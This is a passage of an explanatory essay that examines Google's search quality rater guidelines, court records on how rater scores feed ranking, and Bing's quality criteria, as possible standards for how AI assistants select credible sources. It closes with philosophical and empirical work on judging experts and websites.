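# Search quality rating standards as a definition of credible evidence for AI assistants

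## Search raters, their guidelines and assistants that cite sources

In search quality rating, a search company pays people to score web pages and search results against written instructions, so that it can tell whether its software finds good pages. Google runs a large programme of this kind, using contract workers as raters. It publishes their instructions as the Search Quality Rater Guidelines (the "rater guidelines"), a 182-page manual that sets out what makes a page trustworthy and which topics call for a stricter standard.

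The manual may also be useful for AI assistants. Many of them now search the web before they answer, write the answer from the documents they retrieve, and attach citations. These grounded assistants need a rule for source selection, which means choosing which of the retrieved documents to rely on and cite. Google has spent years writing and revising the manual for a related problem, and researchers have begun to adapt it. How well it could work for assistants depends a good deal on what raters do with it and what Google does with their scores.

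### What raters do

Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines: An Overview* (2023) lists about 16,000 raters: 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they speak more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ them, and every rater has to pass a test on the guidelines. Each rater stands in for search users in one place and language. Google tells raters to set aside their own opinions, religion and politics, and to represent "the cultural standards of their rating locale".

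Google samples perhaps a few hundred searches to examine one kind of query or one proposed change to its ranking, and assigns them to a group of raters. The raters score every page in the results in two ways.

The Page Quality rating measures how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of the search query, on a scale from Lowest to Highest. Raters give Lowest to any page with a harmful or deceptive purpose. For other pages, they weigh the content, the people behind it and their reputation. Google's example of a Highest page is an influenza reference page on a medical site that people regard as one of the best of its type.

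The Needs Met rating measures how well a result serves the person who typed a given query. The rater first works out what that person probably wanted, using the query and sometimes the person's location, and then picks a point on a different scale.

| Needs Met rating | When a rater gives it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query clearly seeks one specific result, and this is that result |
| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor reading of the query |
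| Moderately Meets | The result is helpful for such a reading |
| Slightly Meets | The result is less helpful for such a reading, or helpful only for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | The result fails all or almost all users, for instance because it is off topic |

When someone in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman", a page about Batman, a city in Turkey, is rated Fails to Meet. Almost nobody searching from Anaheim wants the city, so the page fails however good it is. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) lists the kinds of intent that raters must distinguish: finding information (with a separate class for questions that have a short factual answer), doing something, reaching a particular website, visiting a place in person, and mixtures of these.

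One score mostly measures trust and the other, Needs Met, mostly measures relevance. For queries that seek information, however, raters also consider under Needs Met whether the result is accurate and trustworthy, along with whether it fits the query and is up to date. An inaccurate page can therefore lose marks on both scales.

### From single ratings to one number

No single rating changes where a page appears in Google's results, partly because there are too many pages for raters to assess. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages. Even if it held only 100 billion, each of the 16,000 raters would have to read more than six million, and many would change before the rater got to them. Ratings also leave out information that ranking requires, such as signs that a page is spam, unsafe or out of date.

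So Google pools the ratings. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, explained the method when he testified on 18 October 2023 in the US government's antitrust case against the company. According to the transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023), raters judge pairs of a query and a result, and Google combines those judgements into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into one for the whole sample. This final score, which Google calls information satisfaction, runs from 0 to 100 and is based mainly on the relevance of the results and the reliability of their sources. Google tracks page quality separately and sets yearly targets for both measures.

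Nayak admitted that it is tricky to define what one point of information satisfaction is worth, but said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index altogether would lower the score by roughly half a point. This suggests that an average over all kinds of searches is a coarse measure. A change could do real damage to answers on one medical question and hardly affect the total.

The most common example of rating at work is the side-by-side experiment. A rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one from the current system and one with the proposed change, and records which set is better and why. According to Rijo's account of the company's figures, Google ran 124,942 of these experiments in 2023, as well as 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 live experiments on real traffic. Tests with raters outnumbered live experiments by more than forty to one. Google launched 4,781 changes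 that year.

That ratio is surprising, since Google has to pay raters but not live users. Nayak explained that clicks are misleading, especially about quality. People click on lurid headlines, and when Google demotes clickbait, users may look for it anyway, so the change looks like a loss in the live experiment. Overall, Nayak said, page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". Google had a reason to stress this in court, because the government was arguing that its large store of click data gave it an unfair advantage. Still, the point matters for training assistants on user approval, because more popular answers can be less reliable.

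For years Google held that a higher score meant a better search engine, "almost as an article of faith", in Nayak's phrase. Its data scientists then looked for a link between information satisfaction and how much people use search. They found a roughly linear relationship over the range they studied, but warned that it might not hold outside that range. Court redactions hide the size of the effect. The finding supports the claim that users notice quality even when nobody tells them of a change, but it is weaker support for the claim that they come away better informed, since people may return to a service for many reasons.

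The test set-up also affects the number. In trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, says that Google decided some years ago to run all its rater experiments with mobile results. The department used this to argue that Google's tests understated Bing's quality on desktop computers.

### Ratings as training data

Google has long separated ratings from ranking in its public statements. When it announced the 2023 revision of the guidelines, Google (2023) wrote that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". This is true of a single rating and the page it concerns, but the court records show that ratings do more than grade the system from outside.

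The clearest case is RankEmbed, a model that turns a query and a page each into a list of numbers and scores the match by how close the two lists are. In its remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that RankEmbed and its successor, RankEmbedBERT, rely mainly on a share of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores. The Justice Department's slides show that Google also uses rating data to train how two other components are integrated into ranking. According to another trial exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's notes of a call with the engineer Hyung-Jin Kim (*February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, 2025), most ranking signals are made by fitting a curve to relevant data, such as page content, user clicks and raters' labels.

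Although a single rating does not affect the ranking of the page it describes, ratings together help shape the functions that rank every page, including the vast majority that no rater has seen. Google hints at this in its overview, which mentions that ratings supply "positive and negative examples" for improving its systems.

In the remedies opinion, the court ordered Google to share some of its click and query data with competitors, but the plaintiffs conceded that Google need not hand over the raters' scores. Those scores are not public, so a developer who adopts the public rater guidelines for an assistant lacks the millions of ratings that Google uses to turn the guidelines into a ranking.

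### The editions

Google did not originally plan to publish the manual. According to Rijo, copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and in 2013 the company released an abridged edition of 43 pages, when the raters' own copy had 161. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* compared the abridged edition with the latest leaked copy and counted at least 34 changes, including the removal of much of the material on local search. Google published the full text, then 160 pages, in November 2015 after rewriting it for mobile phones. Google (2015) described the guidelines as a reflection of "what Google thinks search users want", which is a more modest claim than a definition of credible evidence.

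Nayak said Google published the guidelines to be open about what it is trying to build and to guide webmasters, and in the same answer called them "our product spec". A specification here is a written statement of desired behaviour, exact enough to train or test a system against. In May 2026, however, Google's search advocate John Mueller said the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported. The two remarks are broadly compatible, because the guidelines describe the results Google wants and the ranking software is Google's attempt to produce them by other means.

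Google has kept expanding its rater guidelines. It added their central idea, E-A-T (expertise, authoritativeness and trust), in 2013 or 2014 (accounts differ). In July 2022 it revised its definition of high-stakes topics, which the guidelines call "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), to mean subjects on which bad content could seriously harm someone's health, finances or safety, or society at large. On 15 December 2022 it added experience to E-A-T, making it E-E-A-T, with trust at the centre and the other three supporting it. A March 2024 edition made significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page.

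Google published two editions of the manual in 2025. The 23 January edition grew from 170 to 181 pages, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) attributed much of the growth to material on spam. Google aligned the criteria for the lowest ratings with its spam policies and defined generative AI for the first time. Under this edition, raters can give a Lowest rating to a page whose main content was generated by automated tools with little added value. Google told Search Engine Land that the 11 September edition was a minor update, as reported in *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. It revised the definitions of high-stakes topics and added examples for rating AI-written answers. It was still the current edition in October 2026.

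### How a grounded assistant picks its sources

Those AI-written answers are AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google also offers AI Mode, which replaces the usual list of links with an AI answer. In November 2026 the company opened a hub for its documentation on ranking (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*). One of the new documents, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, describes how these products choose the pages they link to. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the document's four steps.

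Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

1. Google runs an ordinary search. Its systems check that the ranked results are relevant to the question, and pass snippets of those pages to the language model as the basis for an overview.
2. The model may run related searches, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. For this question it might look up ibuprofen and the kidneys, or particular classes of blood pressure drug, and so bring in pages that the first search missed.
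3. The model writes its response from the results, which is the grounding, and then cites and links to pages that support what it has written. Google calls this second half corroboration.
4. Google's systems decide which supporting links to show and in what form: a small icon in the text, a card that groups several sources, a carousel. They balance relevance and quality signals from Search ranking against a clear layout and a diverse set of helpful sources.

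If the model writes first in the third step and finds supporting pages afterwards, the linked page may not be the one that shaped the sentence. Readers can check attribution by following the link to see whether the source contains the claim, but they still have to judge the source's credibility on that claim, because an answer can accurately quote an unreliable page.

Credibility affects this process almost entirely through ranking. The first two steps draw on Google's index and ranked results, and the fourth falls back on ranking's quality signals. Google describes its AI features as "integrated directly" with its core ranking and quality systems. The model doesn't grade pages against the rater guidelines in any of the four steps. But Google fits many of its quality signals partly to raters' scores, so the guidelines still influence, at several removes, which sources an AI Overview cites.

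Something similar is true of Gemini, Google's stand-alone assistant, which can use a product named FastSearch to ground its responses. The notes of another call, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), cite FastSearch as proof of how good RankEmbed is. According to the notes, RankEmbed is extremely fast and does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. Nayak had said at trial that its successor helped particularly with rare queries, so the weakness may have shrunk. Any remaining weakness would matter for an assistant, because people ask assistants long and unusual questions.

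For some searches, the web has little good material, a situation known as a data void. Ranking can't fix this, so the sensible response is to hold back. Google says in a document about AI Overviews and AI Mode that it limits AI Overviews on such searches. Google also lets users influence which sources stand out. *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* describes changes that make links from a person's chosen Preferred Sources easy to spot in AI answers, though a favourite site may not be reliable.

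### What a borrowed standard would have to do

An assistant built without Google's ranking signals has a harder task. If its developers borrow the rater guidelines, a model has to apply the text directly to a handful of pages for each question. For that to work, the standard has to meet five conditions.

1. It must measure what makes evidence credible. Google's overview is explicit that "encyclopedia pages are not necessarily higher quality than humor pages", since Page Quality tracks how well a page serves its own purpose. That is fair to comedians. But a superb joke about ibuprofen is no evidence about ibuprofen, and a rule for source selection has to be able to tell the difference.

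2. It must give the same verdict in different hands. In a blog post on its raters, Google described the guidelines as a "clear, uniform definition" for all of them to use, and pooling softens whatever disagreement remains. An assistant that judges a page once, for one answer, has nothing to average that judgement with. If two models, or the same model on two days, grade the page differently, users will get different sources for no good reason.

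3. Following it must improve the sources an assistant uses and the answers it gives. Google tested its measure against how much people search. The corresponding test for an assistant is whether its answers are more often correct, and better sources need not guarantee that, because a model can misread a good page.

4. Its preferences among publishers and viewpoints must be defensible. Every standard of quality favours somebody. According to the notes of the call with Kim, Google's own page quality score is largely static and belongs mostly to the site, so an established publisher carries its standing from one query to the next. A searcher who distrusts the first result can try the second. An assistant that folds its sources into a single answer leaves less room for that, and so owes a better account of whom it trusts and why.

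5. It must still work once publishers write for it. A public manual tells honest webmasters what Google values, and it tells the others too. Kim started Google's page quality team about 17 years before the 2025 call, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and turning out thousands of articles on each topic to catch search traffic. People still complain about quality, the notes of the call continue, and AI makes it worse.

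## Page quality: how well a page serves its purpose

The Page Quality rating is the part of the rater guidelines that looks most like a test of credible evidence, but a page can serve its purpose well without being evidence of anything. The September 2025 edition sets out three steps for the rating, to be taken in a fixed order (Google, 2025).

1. Work out the true purpose of the page. If the purpose is harmful or deceptive, the page gets Lowest.
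2. Check whether the page could harm people or society, or is untrustworthy or spammy. If so, it gets Lowest.
3. Otherwise, judge how well the page achieves its purpose.

### Finding the purpose

A page's purpose is usually obvious, as with a currency converter or a shop. Google's example of a harder case is a site where people post photographs with mouths drawn on them. Its purpose is humour or artistic expression, which Google counts as beneficial. Other beneficial purposes include sharing information, describing a personal experience, giving an opinion, selling a product and letting people answer each other's questions. A page that exists only to make money for its owner, with little or no attempt to help visitors, gets the Lowest rating.

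The purpose also determines how a rater divides up the page. Main content is anything that directly helps the page achieve its purpose. It always includes the title, and can include text, video, a working calculator or users' comments. Supplementary content, such as navigation links, makes the page easier to use without directly serving its purpose. Customer reviews may be main content on one page and supplementary on another. Ads are whatever the owner displays to make money, including affiliate links, which earn the site money when a reader follows them and buys something. Ads alone neither raise nor lower a rating, because many good sites couldn't exist without them. However, Google holds a site responsible for the overall quality of its ads.

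### The harm screen

Google sorts Lowest pages into three overlapping families:

- Harmful pages encourage or cause injury to the reader or to others, promote hatred of a group, or misinform people in ways that could hurt them.
- Untrustworthy pages include scams, false claims to medical credentials and ads dressed up as search results. A medical site that gives no information about who runs it belongs here too, as does an informational page with so many errors that readers would stop relying on it.
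- Spammy pages include gibberish, hacked pages and mass-produced copies that add nothing for visitors.

Raters can give a page the Lowest rating on strong suspicion that it is malicious, without proof. They judge harm by the page's likely effect on the most vulnerable people who might see it. Government, university and charity sites go through the same screen. One of Google's examples is a page on the U.S. Green Building Council's website that repeats the words "Buy Xanax". The council is respectable, but the page gets Lowest because somebody has planted a drug advert on it.

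An assistant could use this screen almost unchanged to exclude pages that it should never cite as fact. It can conclude much less when a page passes, because Google deliberately lets through a great deal of one-sided, distasteful and controversial material.

### The scale

Pages that survive the screen go on to the third step, where the rater places them on the rest of the scale.

| Rating | What a page needs to receive it |
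|---|---|
| Lowest | Failure at the harm screen, or content so poor that the page fails its purpose |
| Low | A single significant fault, such as weak main content, intrusive ads, a mildly negative reputation or too little E-E-A-T |
| Medium | Nothing wrong but nothing special, or real strengths offset by mild faults |
| High | A beneficial purpose that the page achieves well, thanks to at least one of good main content, a positive reputation or high E-E-A-T |
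| Highest | The same, to a very high degree |

The scale has a half step between each pair of neighbouring ratings (Lowest+, Low+, Medium+ and High+), which makes nine possible ratings. A rater who hesitates between two ratings should choose the lower, and one who hesitates between three should choose the middle. Google tells raters not to struggle with any single decision.

Raters judge the main content on effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy. Effort is how much a person actively worked to make the content satisfying. Translating a poem or building a translation service takes effort, but running thousands of existing pages through free translation software without checking them does not. Using generative AI doesn't by itself determine the level of effort. Content is original if it isn't available elsewhere or if it first appeared on this page. It must show enough talent or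 skill for the page's purpose, though Google asks raters to be lenient about personal posts, such as a video of someone's first attempt at a hobby. Accuracy applies to informational pages, and on high-stakes topics it includes agreement with expert consensus.

How much each test counts depends on the page's purpose. Skill matters for a how-to video, originality and talent for a work of art, and expert consensus for medical advice.

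### Three pages about a colonoscopy

Suppose a rater receives three pages about preparing for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel that requires the patient to take strong laxatives beforehand. The first is a hospital's instructions, the second is a forum thread in which patients describe how they got through the night before, and the third is a comic essay about that night.

Their purposes are to advise, to share experience and to amuse, and Google accepts all of these as beneficial.

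The harm screen needs more care because bad advice on this subject could damage someone's health. The hospital page passes if its instructions are sound. The thread passes if its tips are safe and consistent with what doctors agree on, but a page full of replies telling people with worrying symptoms to skip the examination would get the Lowest rating, however sincere the writers were. Google's explicit exemption for satire covers only topics that are not high-stakes, so a rater would still have to check that the essay's jokes don't mislead anyone in a harmful way. Humour on a serious subject is acceptable in itself, and Google lists a funny video by a non-expert about the frustration of doing taxes as a valuable way to share experience on a high-stakes topic.

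In the third step, the rater applies different standards to each page. The hospital page needs accuracy and medical expertise, and it benefits from the hospital's reputation. Google gives a Highest rating to a comparable page of hospital health information and cites Wikipedia for the hospital's ranking among the top four in the United States.

The forum thread needs many thoughtful replies from people who have had the procedure, and usernames are enough to identify them. Google's closest example, which it rates Highest, is a question-and-answer page about how long most cancer patients live, where non-experts describe how long a relative lived after diagnosis.

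The essay needs to be original and funny. The guidelines give a satirical article on a well-known humour site a High rating. A rater could therefore correctly score all three colonoscopy pages High or better.

### Why a high rating is weak evidence

A page's credibility depends on the question being asked, but its Page Quality rating is the same for every question. If someone asks an assistant how long before a colonoscopy they must stop eating solid food, the hospital page is the obvious source. The thread might contain what one patient remembers a clinic saying, and the essay might contain a number picked because it was funny. But the Page Quality scores give the assistant no reason to prefer the hospital page. If the person asks instead whether people manage to get any sleep the night before, the thread is probably the best source.

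In Google's cancer example, a page of stories from patients' relatives gets the Highest rating because, Google says, it is about experience and not medical advice. Elsewhere, Google reserves life expectancy under different liver cancer treatments for experts. Those judgements are reasonable for a search engine, because a visitor can see at once that the page is a set of personal stories. But the stories come only from relatives who chose to post them, so they can't answer a statistical question like "How long do most cancer patients live?" An assistant that treated the Highest rating as permission to turn them into a survival figure would mislead people on a matter of life and death.

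Scores can also put sources in the wrong order. A short Wikipedia article on baroque pearls gets Medium, because there is nothing wrong with it but not much to it, while the satirical article gets High. If both were about pearls, an assistant that sorted by Page Quality would choose the satirical article over the Wikipedia one.

To earn a High rating for its main content, an informational page must be accurate and must agree with expert consensus where there is one. Mild errors point to a Low rating, and harmful or numerous errors to Lowest. Google's example of a Low page is a list of the world's tallest mountains that leaves out Everest. An assistant could therefore fix much of the problem by recording each page's purpose and comparing scores only among informational pages. This would take very little extra work because raters already have to identify the purpose.

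It wouldn't be a complete repair, for two reasons.

A page can be rated High because of its publisher. Any one of good main content, a positive reputation or high E-E-A-T is enough, and for the hospital page Google cites the site's reputation and E-E-A-T, not the content. An error would still count against the page if the rater noticed it, but Google asks raters to spend "a few minutes" on the main content and to research doubtful claims only as far as the task time allows, and most raters are not doctors. A high score for a medical page therefore often means that it comes from a respected publisher and that nobody noticed a mistake. The score is still useful, since a good hospital is probably right more often than a random website, but it is better evidence about the hospital than about any particular sentence on the page.

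Second, many pages have more than one purpose. People in the colonoscopy thread share experiences but also give advice, and a newspaper editorial may both inform and persuade. Google gives a High rating to an editorial in Minnesota's largest newspaper that welcomes a new football coach to the state university. The editorial is well written and clearly labelled as opinion, but nobody should cite it as an impartial assessment of the coach. Many pages like these won't fit cleanly into either "informational" or "other".

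Still, raters can try to check facts, which Google's ranking software could do only poorly as of 2023. Google said in its overview of the guidelines that year that its systems often can't determine "from the words or images alone" whether something is incorrect, so they rely on clues such as how many good pages link to it.

### What matters to a reader and what matters to a model

Low scores can mislead an assistant too. Google rates a cheesecake recipe page Low solely because large ads push the recipe down the page and the pictures around it are shocking and racy. A butterbeer recipe page gets Low because readers have to scroll past ads and reviews of other food to find the recipe. Both recipes may still be correct. Such pages waste people's time and try their patience, but a model that extracts the text still gets the recipe.

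Google tries to stop raters from rating pages on their looks. It remarks that "this is not a beauty contest" in its comments on a cluttered forum page about washing ballet shoes. But it rates the page Medium despite finding its E-E-A-T high, so the clutter did lower the rating.

Some features of a page matter about as much to a model as to a reader, and a few matter more.

| Feature of the page | Effect on a human visitor | Effect on a model that only extracts text |
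|---|---|---|
| Ads that interrupt the text | Annoying, and grounds for Low | Slight, if the software strips them out |
| Filler above the answer | Wasted scrolling, and grounds for Low | More text to process |
| Ads disguised as content | Deceptive, and grounds for Lowest | Possibly worse, because visual clues disappear |
| White text on a white background | Unreadable, and grounds for Lowest | As readable as any other text |
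| A calculator or a video | Can earn Highest | Perhaps an almost empty page |
| Original material | Something new to read | Helps to separate independent sources from copies |

Disguised ads are the most worrying item in the table. Google describes a question-and-answer page about a Volvo part on which a "sponsored answer" appears in the same format as the real one. A careful visitor may notice the label, but if the software that extracts the text drops it, nothing in the model's input identifies the answer as an advert. Models that process an image of the page receive more of what a visitor sees, but the same designs can mislead them.

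Google values original pages because copies crowd them out and give visitors nothing new. Originality deserves more weight in an assistant than those reasons suggest, because copied claims aren't independent evidence. If five pages repeat a claim and four copied it from the fifth, the assistant has one source and shouldn't be five times as confident.

Google tells raters not to mark down an otherwise trustworthy site for having a paywall, but when a page's main content requires a subscription, the rater ends the task without giving an overall score. Much careful journalism and research is behind paywalls, and an assistant with licensed access to it would need another way to judge it.

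### Microsoft's version

Microsoft has published two accounts of content quality in its search engine, Bing. They describe ranking rather than instruct raters, so they are much shorter and vaguer than Google's guidelines, but they divide the subject differently.

In December 2014 the Bing program manager Michael Basilyan, in *The Role of Content Quality in Bing Ranking*, split content quality into three parts. Authority is whether people can trust the content, its author or the website. Utility is whether the page is useful and detailed enough for its intended audience, and it includes the effort and expertise that went into the page. Presentation covers design and ads. Bing's ranking combined content quality with topical relevance (whether the page addresses the query) and context, such as the searcher's location.

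Basilyan's main example was a search for breast cancer symptoms, which returned many incomplete pages written hastily by non-experts. For health topics, Bing preferred documents by professionals from well-known sources. Basilyan also criticised a page by an author identified only as "admin", with at least four ads above the main content. Under Microsoft's scheme, the anonymous author counts against the page's authority and the ads count against its presentation. A developer could therefore consider authority and ignore presentation, which is much harder with Google's single score.

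The scheme had changed by March 2025. In Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025), "quality and credibility" is the second most important factor in ranking, after relevance. It covers clarity of purpose, usability, presentation and authority, and Microsoft now breaks authority down into four questions:

- What kinds of site link to this one?
- Is the content balanced, or does it promote violence or resort to name-calling?
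- Does the site separate fact from opinion?
- Is the material first-hand, and if not, does the site credit its source?

The last two are closer to what an assistant needs than most of Google's criteria. Microsoft says, for instance, that a first-hand account on a personal blog could have more authority than unsourced content. But the question about fact and opinion raises the same problem as the joke page, because under Microsoft's rule clearly labelled satire has more authority than satire that hides what it is. The label makes the satire more honest, but it doesn't make it better evidence about its subject.

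None of the four questions covers whether the content is true, so a calm, well-linked page that credits its sources could satisfy them all and still be wrong. Google does tell raters, though only briefly, to check accuracy. For source selection, a developer would do better to combine the two approaches by keeping presentation separate from authority, as Microsoft does, testing accuracy directly, as Google does, and storing the page's purpose with the result.

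## Trust, expertise and reputation

Since a High rating can rest on reputation or E-E-A-T alone, a lot depends on how raters decide whom to trust.

### The four parts of E-E-A-T

The January 2025 edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), defines the four parts as follows:

- Experience is first-hand or life experience of the topic. Someone who reviews a product after using it has experience, and someone who "reviews" it without using it doesn't.
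- Expertise is the knowledge or skill that the topic requires. For advice on rewiring a house, a skilled electrician has it, but an enthusiast for antique homes who knows nothing about wiring doesn't.
- Authoritativeness is how far people know the creator or website as a go-to source. For renewing a passport, that source is the official government page.
- Trust is how accurate, honest, safe and reliable the page is.

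How much trust a page needs depends on its purpose. An online shop needs secure payments and reliable customer service, while a harmless joke on social media needs very little trust. On high-stakes topics, some pages need only experience, but others need expertise.

Trust overrides experience, expertise and authority. Google's example is a financial scam by a highly experienced and expert scammer, whom everyone considers the go-to person on running scams. The page still has low E-E-A-T because it is untrustworthy. A rater can use experience, expertise and authority to judge whether someone is able to give good information, but not whether they will. These qualities can support a judgement of trust, but any serious reason for distrust outweighs them.

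The definition of trust is slightly awkward because it includes accuracy, which is often what the rater is trying to find out. A rater who could already tell that a page was accurate would have much less need to research its author. When raters can't check accuracy, they often rely on the other three qualities instead.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. In Goldman's account, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, whereas a reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert. Google's "expertise" is close to actual expertise in this sense, and its "authoritativeness" is mostly reputation. The passport page has a different kind of authority, which reputation can't confer, because the government sets the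 rules for passports.

### Three kinds of evidence

Raters can draw on three kinds of evidence about E-E-A-T:

- what the website or creator says about itself, for instance on an "About us" page
- what independent sources say about it
- what the page itself shows

Self-description is a starting point. If it conflicts with what reputable independent sources say, Google tells raters to trust the independent sources.

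A page can be good evidence of its creator's skill when that skill is easy to see. Google's example is a video of someone styling hair, where viewers can watch the stylist work and read other people's comments. A page about drug doses doesn't offer the same evidence, because a wrong dose looks much like a right one to most readers.

A clear conflict of interest counts against a source. Google thinks a review by someone who owns the product can be very valuable, but is warier of reviews by the manufacturer or by an influencer the manufacturer pays.

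### How raters research a reputation

Reputation research is compulsory in every Page Quality task. Google sets out four steps.

1. Find out who is responsible for the site and, if it is someone else, who created the content. For a magazine article, that includes the journalist. If the same person or company publishes in several places, the rater researches the person or company behind them all.
2. Search for the name but exclude the site's own pages. For IBM, one suggested search is [ibm -site:ibm.com], in which the minus sign removes every result from ibm.com. Another adds the word "reviews". The company's official social media pages don't count as independent sources either.
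3. Look for credible information written by people, such as news articles, Wikipedia entries, forum discussions and recommendations by experts. Raters ignore traffic statistics, because popularity is not evidence of a good or bad reputation.
4. Check that the information suits the topic. A site can be the place to go for funny videos and a poor source on money. On high-stakes topics, the opinions that matter are those of experts in the field, and a recommendation from a professional society is strong evidence.

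Reviews and news reports on other websites can reveal problems that aren't visible on the page itself. One of Google's examples is a normal-looking shop that sells children's jungle gyms. Reviews on several other websites describe customers who sent money and received nothing, and a news article reports financial fraud. Google also warns that anyone can write a review, including the shop's owner, so raters should read many reviews and consider their content as well as their star ratings. They should give credible reports of fraud much more weight than a complaint about one rude clerk.

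For professionals, the evidence can include degrees, citations, expert co-authors and employment history, though publishers can fake some of these. For an influencer, it may be comments by other influencers in the same field.

Raters often find nothing about a source's reputation, because many small businesses rely on word of mouth and many people post under usernames to protect their privacy. Google treats a missing reputation as neither good nor bad, and tells raters to pay extra attention to the page's other qualities, especially on high-stakes topics.

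### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Raters face a very old problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman considers a layperson who hears two apparent experts disagree and has no opinions about the field solid enough to decide between them. He lists five sources of evidence that might help, and most have some counterpart in Google's rater guidelines.

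| Goldman's source of evidence | Main difficulty for a layperson | Nearest equivalent for a rater |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Key premises are often impossible to check, and polish can look like mastery | A few minutes spent reading the main content |
| Agreement from other experts | The others may simply have followed the first | Expert consensus on high-stakes topics |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | The layperson needs a reason to trust the appraisers | Awards, degrees and recommendations by professional societies |
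| Interests and biases | Both sides may have them, or a whole field may share one | The rule on conflicts of interest |
| Track records | They are often unavailable | Customer reviews, or a newspaper's history of good reporting |

Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from an argument between experts without fully understanding it. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Levy seems right about public disputes, where people with something to sell can afford to prepare.

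On agreement, Goldman shows with some simple probability theory that a second expert may add nothing. Suppose that expert X endorses a claim H. How strongly this supports H depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that X would endorse H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would endorse it if it were false. If Y then endorses H as well, the ratio becomes:

[P(X endorses H, if H is true) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is true)] ÷ [P(X endorses H, if H is false) × P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

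If Y repeats whatever X believes, both terms for Y equal 1 and Y's agreement makes no difference. Y's agreement also makes no difference if Y follows X only 80% of the time, provided Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose that X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X is then four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one, so X's endorsement raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. If a second, equally good expert judges independently and also endorses the claim, the ratio rises to 16 and the probability to about 94%. Endorsements from people who blindly follow X leave the probability at 80%, however many there are.

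For reputation research, Google requires sources to be independent of the site that the rater is investigating, but not of each other. A rater who finds several outside articles praising a clinic has met that requirement, even if they all took their praise from the same hospital ranking.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions. The gap is large enough that anyone comparing such studies should find out who paid for them. It doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

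Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence, because some claims that only an expert can make become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must have some special way of knowing. A layperson who has verified a few experts this way can then give some credit to the people those experts train and recommend, so on this view credentials get their value from track records.

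Reputation research should work well for shops, because customer reviews are a simple kind of track record and buyers know whether their order arrived. It is weaker for medical information, because a patient who recovers often can't tell whether the advice helped, so the rater has to rely on what other experts say.

### What fact-checkers do

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) tested how people judge unfamiliar websites. They watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud while working through six online tasks in about 45 minutes. The websites were live, and participants could leave them to search elsewhere. Wineburg and McGrew reported three of the tasks in detail and scored the conclusions against written rubrics. Two people independently scored about a quarter of the data and agreed 92% of the time.

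In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names, with up to five minutes for each site. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

The second task used minimumwage.com, a site arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. It describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for the restaurant and hotel industries, is behind both, but neither site discloses this.

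In the third task, participants had five minutes to find out who paid the legal costs of nine Californian school students who sued over teachers' job protections. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the Academy more reliable than the College | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Average score for describing the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
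| Average score on minimumwage.com before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman or his firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find Welch's name | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Average score for the answer about Welch (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The percentages in the first row appear in Butler, Sargent and Smith's textbook *Introduction to College Research*. Most of the students in fact preferred the College.

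The fact-checkers did well because they soon left the College's page to look elsewhere, after about half a minute on average and eight seconds in one case. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, which means opening new browser tabs to look up a site elsewhere on the web before reading it closely. Many historians and students read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by its own features. Seven of the ten historians remarked on the College article's list of references, and students praised its layout, logo and lack of advertisements.

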